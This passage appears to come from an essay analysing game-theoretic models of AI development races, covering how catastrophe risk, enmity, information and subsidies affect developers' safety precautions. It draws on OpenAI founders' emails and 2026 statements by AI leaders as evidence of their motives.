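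Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already shown with simpler numbers how the danger changes the game. She starts with an ordinary arms race in which a player loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other player if it out-builds them. She then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone may lose 10 and there is nothing left to take.

| | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
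|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| **S** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Game** | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | harmony |

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until the chance of doom reaches 45%, and above 90% a player should stay out even if its rival builds. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. They treat extinction as only ten times as bad as the cost of a research programme, which greatly understates the harm. She argues that people who speak of an arms race have usually not checked which of these situations they are in.

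### Before the race and during it

Tan anticipates part of this objection. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a high enough cost makes restraint stable, describes states that have not yet chosen whether to race. Tan considers a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If that is right, the payoffs when the rival holds back (R and T) no longer matter, and a state need only compare racing too (P) with holding back alone (S).

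Algebra cannot settle whether it is right, because that depends on the rival. Tan points out that AI companies disbanded safety teams in 2024 and that the United States and China sped up while researchers were warning of the danger. But a developer that thought catastrophe unlikely, or the prize enormous, would have done the same because it expected to gain. To show that developers are in the suicide region, one would need evidence that they expect to lose by going ahead and are doing so only because of their rivals.

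There is a little evidence about which outcome developers prefer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Taken at face value, their answers imply that both men prefer a joint pause (R) to racing ahead while others pause (T). But such answers are easy to give when no competitor is offering to stop.

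In Tan's model, a race can also cool down after it has started. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. With a prize of 10 and a 20% risk, the leader would hold back.

The joint-waiting equilibrium is weak when deployment is close. Tan warns that a state that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system first. Suppose the prize is 20 and both states expect safety research to cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Deploying now is worth −5, so neither wants to. At 5%, however, the leader would get 13 and the follower −5. If A knows that B will deploy at that point, A does better by deploying slightly earlier. B then does better by deploying earlier still, and so on back to a time when deployment has a negative expected value. A pause that both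 sides treat as preparation for a race to deploy can therefore unravel, unless they also agree on who deploys or how to divide the prize.

### How the rival responds when one side stops

*Racing to Ruin* examines whether a rival would carry on alone. In its model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each permanently stops. Advancing risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Each firm weighs the extra profit from advancing further against this risk. If another year of scaling would add 10% to a firm's profits but carried a 12% risk of losing everything, the firm would want to stop, unless its rival was about to overtake it.

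Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival were standing still. The first firm to stop knows that doing so will remove its rival's reason to continue, so it can stop without letting the rival win. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, however, there can be equilibria in which both firms race until a disaster occurs.

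The same reasoning applies to Tan's example. Suppose the prize is 10 and A visibly and permanently gives up its project. B no longer has anyone to preempt, so it expects −13 from deploying and 0 from stopping, and it stops too. In the suicide region, then, Tan's payoffs contradict the claim that the rival will deploy whatever happens. The claim could still be true of a rival with different beliefs. If B put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 20%, it would expect to gain 6.8 by deploying alone, and A's withdrawal would not stop it. To argue persuasively for racing, one therefore has to explain why the rival is more optimistic, cannot see that the other side has stopped, or does not believe the stop will last.

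If A has even some doubt that B will deploy, D again affects its choice. With D at 100 and a prize of 10, A does better to wait if it thinks the chance that B will deploy is below 65%. Raising D to 1,000 raises that threshold to 96.5%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which the rival is much less certain to build superintelligence. The United States is about to develop it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to humanity to avoid a 20% risk to itself. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be better to accept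 Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic bomb.

They do not think the example makes a race inevitable, because the 20% is a belief about China that an agreement could change. If inspections lowered it to 5%, the same self-interested state would hold back. The example also assumes that an American project removes the danger from China. If China still had more than about an 11% chance of finishing first, building would expose the United States to a total risk above 20%, and staying out would be safer.

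A US project could also make China more likely to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing raises the chance that opponents will race as well. If so, the United States would be wrong to treat China's plans as fixed. It should compare the total risk if it builds with the total risk if it doesn't, accounting for China's reaction in both cases.

### When caution makes the rival's AI safer

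So far, the rival's AI has been equally dangerous whatever the other side does. Let p′ be the chance of catastrophe if a state waits and its rival deploys. With k = 0, waiting is better in Tan's model when

(p − p′)D > (1 − p)V − I

The right-hand side is 7 if the prize is 10 and p is 20%. With D at 100, a state should wait if waiting would bring the risk from its rival's AI below 13%. With D at 1,000, waiting need only bring that risk below 19.3%, a cut of less than one percentage point. D cancels only if waiting doesn't change the danger. If the rival is more careless, p′ is higher than p, and a larger D becomes a reason to go first, as Tan also notes.

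Safety research is one way to lower p′, because a rival can use it too. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of each side's safety work also protects the other. In one of her cases, the opponent works only on capabilities. An unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent is somewhat more likely than the player to waste a success. The player's best choice is still to work only on safety, even though this gives up a 50% chance of finishing first. Half of its safety work carries over to the opponent, which roughly halves the chance of doom, and that outweighs the lost chance of winning.

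This depends on the opponent using the research, and Grace says some of her friends doubted it would. Her figure of 50% is an assumption, and she calls her models flawed. A company that stops without producing anything a competitor can use gets no such benefit. Still, the case shows that knowing a rival is racing isn't enough to decide whether to race.

Restraint can also lower the risk if the state that holds back still has some chance of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when technological uncertainty is low, a state that pauses while an equally strong rival races still wins about 18% of the time, and its own AI is safe. Pausing therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, so a large enough D can persuade a state to pause even against a rival that races.

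In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the rival never slows. If the leader holds back until the rival has caught up and then races, its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start.

### Does someone else always build it?

Grace disputes, on historical grounds, the premise that somebody will build a valuable technology whatever anyone else does. She lists technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and genetic modification. In the 1970s, biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year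 worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although they have no explicit agreement to abstain and these technologies would, in Grace's view, make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that competition makes every useful technology inevitable, but weaker evidence about AI. Countries that declined to clone people did not expect a rival to gain permanent military superiority by doing it, and delaying a vaccine trial by a few years gave no competitor power over those who waited. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and several states built them.

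Grace also points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in a very strong position to reduce the danger. It could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

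## The "racing to the precipice" model of safety cutting

A developer that decides to race still has to decide how much safety work to cut, from shortening one test by a week to skipping tests altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and several later models build on it. In the model, somebody always builds the AI, so restraint means taking full safety precautions and racing means taking fewer.

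Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

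The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by reducing its safety precautions. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If μ is 10, it can make up for only a tenth of the largest possible gap.

Enmity is e = (W − L)/(W + D), where W is the winner's payoff, L is the loser's payoff and D is the harm from a catastrophe, as in the earlier models. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, e is 0.2, and raising D to 99 lowers it to 0.02. A worse catastrophe therefore makes these teams more careful, even during a race. D cancelled out in Tan's model, but it doesn't here because a team adds to the danger when it cuts corners.

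### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth e, but only if the AI turns out to be safe, which has probability s. The gain is seε/μ.
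- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

if μ is below en. If μ is en or more, every team takes full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and e = μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers en to 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk falls to 0. With five teams and e back at 1, each team chooses s = 1/5 and the risk is 80%.

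When μ is at least en, full safety is self-enforcing, and it is the only equilibrium in which all teams choose the same level of safety. If every team were skimping on safety, each would lose more than it gained by cutting further, so each would prefer to add precautions. Teams in this position need neither penalties nor reassurance to choose full safety.

Below that point, full safety is not an equilibrium, although every team would be better off with it. In the example with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each gets 0.5 if both take full precautions, but only 0.25 in equilibrium.

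### Small cuts and large ones

That example looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but the label depends on how big a cut the teams are considering. Suppose each can choose only between full safety and one lower level:

| | Lower level is 82% | Lower level is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| **R** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **P** | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **S** | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| **Game** | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

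A team that cuts its safety level to 50% while its rival stays at 100% wins seven times out of eight, but half of its wins end in disaster, so it prefers not to cut that far. Cutting to 82% is worth it, because this raises the team's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 at a much smaller risk. The rival then has a reason to cut too. In what Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet, the two teams gradually work their way down to 50%, though neither would have cut that far in one step.

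A two-by-two table can therefore make an agreement look more stable than it is. Two developers might each be unwilling to abandon safety testing while the other continues it, yet still gain by cutting their own testing slightly. Small cuts are probably also harder for an inspector to notice.

### What changes when teams know their capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues next suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to cut corners, while a weak one has to take risks to have a chance. In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses

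s = x/(en − e + 1)

until this reaches 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half the team's capability. The more capable team always wins, and if μ is 2 its capability averages 4/3. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3. With no information the same two teams would have taken full precautions.

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader cuts its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking, which happens at

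s = Δ/e

or at full safety if Δ is at least e. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the gap is that large only a quarter of the time, and the overall risk is 5/12.

These are the risks of disaster in several cases, including the ones above:

| Teams | e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
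| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when both enmity and μ are high, as in the last two rows, but more dangerous in the second row, where enmity is lower. When capability matters a great deal, private knowledge leads to disaster only if every team is weak, because a strong team would win and would be careful. Public knowledge leads to disaster whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens much more often.

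Private knowledge also removes the guarantee of full safety. A little risk remains however large μ is, because every team might be weak enough to cut corners. With public knowledge, full precautions are self-enforcing only when the leader is ahead by at least e.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. It is harder to say the same of companies that compare their models on public benchmarks.

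### More teams

Adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public, but it can raise or lower the risk when they are private. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. With μ = 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are much less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually reduce the risk. They also recommend reducing enmity, for example by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. Promising losers part of the prize would have a similar effect.

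Two recent models support the concern that more competitors mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as more labs join. Each lab may then devote less computing power to capability research, but total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases.

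### Adding luck

In the original model, the most capable team is certain to win unless a rival takes fewer precautions. Research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to a race between two states. Its parameter m, "decisiveness", measures how reliably a lead turns into victory, and plays the same role as 1/σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If m is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. If m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, and the model becomes the original one.

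Here too, luck generally makes a race safer, but it also affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. In a highly decisive race, two states that know they are almost level will cut a lot of safety for a tiny advantage. They quickly become more careful once luck can outweigh that advantage. States that don't know each other's capabilities respond less to luck, because the typical gap between them is wider and small cuts already mattered less.

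Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require, and secrecy and spending grew. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would reduce the danger early on and might increase it near the end.

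The other historical cases in "Racing to the Precipice" are less convincing. The paper contrasts the space race with the missile race. In the space race, everyone could see that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and the United States hurried to catch up. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed it was far behind, when by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival affect effort. But the missile race was about how many weapons to build, and neither case shows that either side cut safety by the amounts the model predicts.

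### When losers can cause disasters too

Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the original model. That assumption fits a single superintelligence that takes over the world, but not a series of dangerous experiments at several companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. Each developer then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both take less care.

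The effect can be large. In the original model, two teams with no information, e = 1 and μ = 2 take full precautions. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's and there is no luck, each team instead cuts its safety to one half, and the risk rises from 0 to 50%. Full safety would then be self-enforcing only if μ were at least 4. The threshold en may therefore be much too optimistic for an industry in which a company in third place can cause a catastrophe.

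### When developers can wait

In the original model, the teams choose once and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk.

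In the original model, under public knowledge, a wider gap between developers is always safer. Stafford and colleagues find that when developers can wait, a gap can be more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a fair chance of working. Such a laggard gambles on deploying early, but if it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and so becomes more careful. If enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, it doesn't try this, so the gap is safer.

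They also find that safety research can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% per attempt, neither state deploys anything while one of them is ahead. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Further advances would reduce the total risk, since the states would already be deploying at full power. This complicates Grace's argument that a cautious developer can protect everyone by sharing safety research, although only when the risk had been deterring a state from deploying.

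A race that lasts also gives the two sides something to trade. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power in return for their promise not to build weapons. The pact can enforce itself because the shared knowledge lets the laggard resume racing if the leader cheats. Cash payments lack this advantage, because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

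### When capability has a price

In the original model, capability is assigned at random, whereas AI developers buy much of theirs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the main version of this model, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Whether expensive computing power makes a race safer depends on how quickly AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more powerful. Jensen and colleagues measure this with a parameter θ. If spending on safety stays the same, raising performance by 1% lowers the odds of a safe outcome by θ%. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Doubling both kinds of spending then multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71 if θ is 2, and by 1.19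 if θ is 0.5. A higher price makes everyone buy less, so it improves safety when θ is above 1 and reduces it when θ is below 1.

A government or chip supplier could also subsidise one developer. A large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because the subsidised developer can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, because the rival may respond by cutting more corners than the subsidised developer can make up for. Under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the developer that feared disaster less was better, because the more fearful one would not cut safety as much to keep up. They computed these results for a finite set of values and did not prove them in general. The result for large subsidies also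 assumes that the prize is fixed, so that a developer with an unbeatable lead gains nothing by going faster.

### Is information dangerous?

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI & Society* in 2016, they added that its lessons depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. The finding about information has held up only in part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that two states that know nothing about their capabilities are never in more danger than two that each know their own. But a developer cannot unlearn how good its models are. The finding also assumes that everybody already understands the danger. In the original model, each team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, so it would learn nothing from a warning sign. A real developer might take the danger more seriously after discovering how powerful its AI had become.

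Publishing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects the outcome and how hostile the rivals are. The original result, that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private, applies best to bitter rivals near the end of a race in which luck matters little.

In the model, teams choose simultaneously and only once, so they cannot respond to what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can respond to each other, but neither can see the other's progress until it deploys. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay before a rival can react is short enough.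 Letting outside evaluators report on undeployed models would shorten that delay.

Even this kind of openness can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. When firms learn of a rival's decision sooner, they lose less by waiting for the rival to stop first. If trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, and a further improvement restores it.

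Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Immediate publication would slow them to the pace they would choose jointly, taking 69 months with a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late, leave out some of the research and also reach foreign rivals.

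## How much developers prefer their own victory to a rival's

The enmity that drives teams to cut safety in "Racing to the Precipice" can have several sources. A developer might mind a rival's safe success because it would lose revenue and standing, because it distrusts what the rival would do with the AI, or because it fears that a hostile state would dominate its country. It may also want to win because it distrusts the rival's safety work, though this is a worry that the rival's AI will fail and not strictly enmity. These motives affect different parts of the payoffs, and a worse catastrophe strengthens some and weakens others.

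### Four reasons to mind losing

If a company that loses the race ends up where it started, L is 0. With W = 1 and D = 9, enmity is then 0.1, and a worse catastrophe or a winner that shared its profits would lower it further. But W also includes money, so a larger market gives a company more reason to build even when its rival holds back. If W doubles to 2, the threshold in Papenhausen's model rises from 10% to 18%, so a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

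Distrust of a rival's values lowers L but does not change W. This distrust matters only if the rival's AI does what its owner wants, so who wins matters more as developers get better at controlling AI. With W = 1 and L = −1, the expected difference between winning and losing is 1 when the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and 1.9 when it is 5%. A developer with this worry would gain little from a share of the profits and would want a say in how the rival uses its AI.

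Fear of domination by a rival state also lowers L, possibly by a lot. A government that considers subjection as bad as extinction has L = −D, which makes enmity 1 however large D is. A worse catastrophe makes ordinary competitors more careful, but not this government if it still considers subjection equally bad.

A developer that distrusts a rival's safety work will think catastrophe more likely if the rival wins, which gives it a motive to prefer its own victory. Because that probability multiplies D, the motive gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. An accident at the rival's laboratory could also strengthen the motive.

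### The saviour premium

Tan examines this last motive in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let p be the risk a developer sees in its own AI and p′ the risk it sees in its rival's. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the advantage of leading over following is

(1 − p)V − I + (p′ − p)D

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the gap between the developer's perceived chance of safe success and its rival's. In Tan's basic model, D cancels out because the two chances are equal.

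In the earlier example, the investment cost is 1, the prize is 10, D = 100 and the developer's own AI carries a 20% risk. If the rival's AI is equally risky, leading is worth 7 more than following. If the developer puts the rival's risk at 30%, the advantage grows to 17, of which 10 is the saviour premium. The developer would then rather lead even if AGI had no economic value. A gap of one percentage point between the two risks would cover the investment cost.

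Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race if they also distrust their rivals' safeguards. This is true if the rival is certain to deploy. If it might not, D also counts in favour of waiting. In the example, waiting is better than going first if the chance that the rival deploys is below 43%. Raising D to 1,000 raises that threshold to 64%, so greater fear can favour restraint even in a developer that thinks itself safer. As D grows, the threshold approaches p/p′, which is two-thirds here, so fear of catastrophe makes this developer keener to lead only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy.

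Two rivals can each believe that their own AI is safer, but they cannot both be right. Suppose A and B each put their own risk at 20% and the other's at 30%, so each counts a premium of 10 for going first. If both AIs actually carry a 25% risk, neither developer makes anyone safer by winning. Tan connects this with what Bostrom and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse": when well-meaning actors decide independently whether to do something risky, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to go ahead. Here, the developer that most overestimates its own safety work would have the most reason to launch first.

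Such beliefs can also change the type of game. These are one developer's payoffs in Papenhausen's model with W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9:

| | Both risks 15% | Own 15%, rival's 25% | Own 5%, rival's 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −1.35 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| **S** | −2.20 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| **Game** | stag hunt | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |

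A developer that thinks worse of its rival has more to lose by holding back alone, since the gap between P and S grows from 0.85 to 1.25, but it would still make the same choice if the rival stopped. If it thinks better of its own work, T rises above R, and it would build even if the rival stopped. Two developers who each think this way would need an enforced agreement, although an observer who put both risks at 15% would see a stag hunt.

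### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

A lawsuit made public many of the emails of OpenAI's founders, which give an unusually full record of their motives. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was worried about who would hold power and did not mention an accident there.

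Musk gave similar reasons in court in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's origin to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance".

The founders soon distrusted one another too. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to the control Musk wanted over a for-profit OpenAI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. This is better evidence of distrust than the complaints about Google, because they risked losing their main backer. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they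 committed to stay. But Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in their email that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to defend itself against Musk's suit, so it had a reason to choose emails that supported its side. The trial did not settle whose account of the company's mission was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

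China and commercial standing also come up in the emails. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed a for-profit company followed at some point by a government project. In January 2018, Musk warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

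Brockman answered the same day that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. This implies low enmity, since it treats losing to a rival as far better than a catastrophe. But the passage was about keeping the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was partly describing how the company should present itself.

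In the same email, Brockman said he believed OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. A saviour premium rests on this kind of belief, and Brockman's turned out to be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

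There is less evidence about other companies. According to Tan, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI, which he started in 2023, as a "maximum truth-seeking" corrective to OpenAI and Google. Altman has described American-led, democratic AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. Tan treats all three as claims to be better at safety than rivals, but only Amodei's reason is clearly about safety. Altman's is about who would control the AI, and Musk's may be as much about the AI's values as about accidents. Distrust of who would control a rival's AI, or of its values, lowers L but does not add to the saviour premium.

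### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

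OpenAI's promise to stop racing and help a qualifying rival meant disregarding the revenue and standing it would lose. But it could still race against a project whose values or safety work it distrusted, and OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. A developer that thinks it is the safest can make such a promise sincerely and never find a rival it considers good enough to help.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's latest statement of its principles, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It no longer includes the Charter's promise to step aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) noticed. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is closer to a promise of mutual restraint than to the Charter's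 promise, under which OpenAI would have accepted losing to a suitable rival, though Altman does not specify what would trigger a pause.

Altman did not mention the Charter or withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. OpenAI seems to have let the promise lapse without formally revoking it.

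OpenAI's dealings with investors had already suggested that it cared who won. The Information reported that OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 to stop backing several rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The request was not binding. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Neither act broke the Charter, because OpenAI could say that no rival had met the Charter's conditions. But a company that did not mind losing to a careful competitor would have little reason to discourage investors from funding one.

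### What people say about losing, and what they do

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. He added, in remarks that Curi and colleagues quote, that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this makes defeat as bad as extinction, which means an enmity of 1. But Bessent was assuming that China would race, so his remarks show that he prefers both countries racing (P) to the United States pausing alone (S). They don't show whether he would want to race if China had verifiably stopped.

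Within the companies, some researchers see little difference in safety between the leading competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Pachocki's judgement applied to every laboratory, including his own. If these views are right, the gap in the saviour premium is small. But with D at 100, a gap of two percentage points is worth 2, which is twice the investment cost in Tan's example.

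In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Almost anybody would prefer not building it to such a catastrophe. Their statement doesn't show how they rank mutual restraint against a gamble on winning safely, or against a rival's safe success. The post itself, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, reveals more about enmity toward rivals. It describes commercial competition as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power, but it also describes the most capable systems as something countries increasingly need. OpenAI thus welcomes commercial rivals in principle, while treating rivalry between countries as a matter of security.

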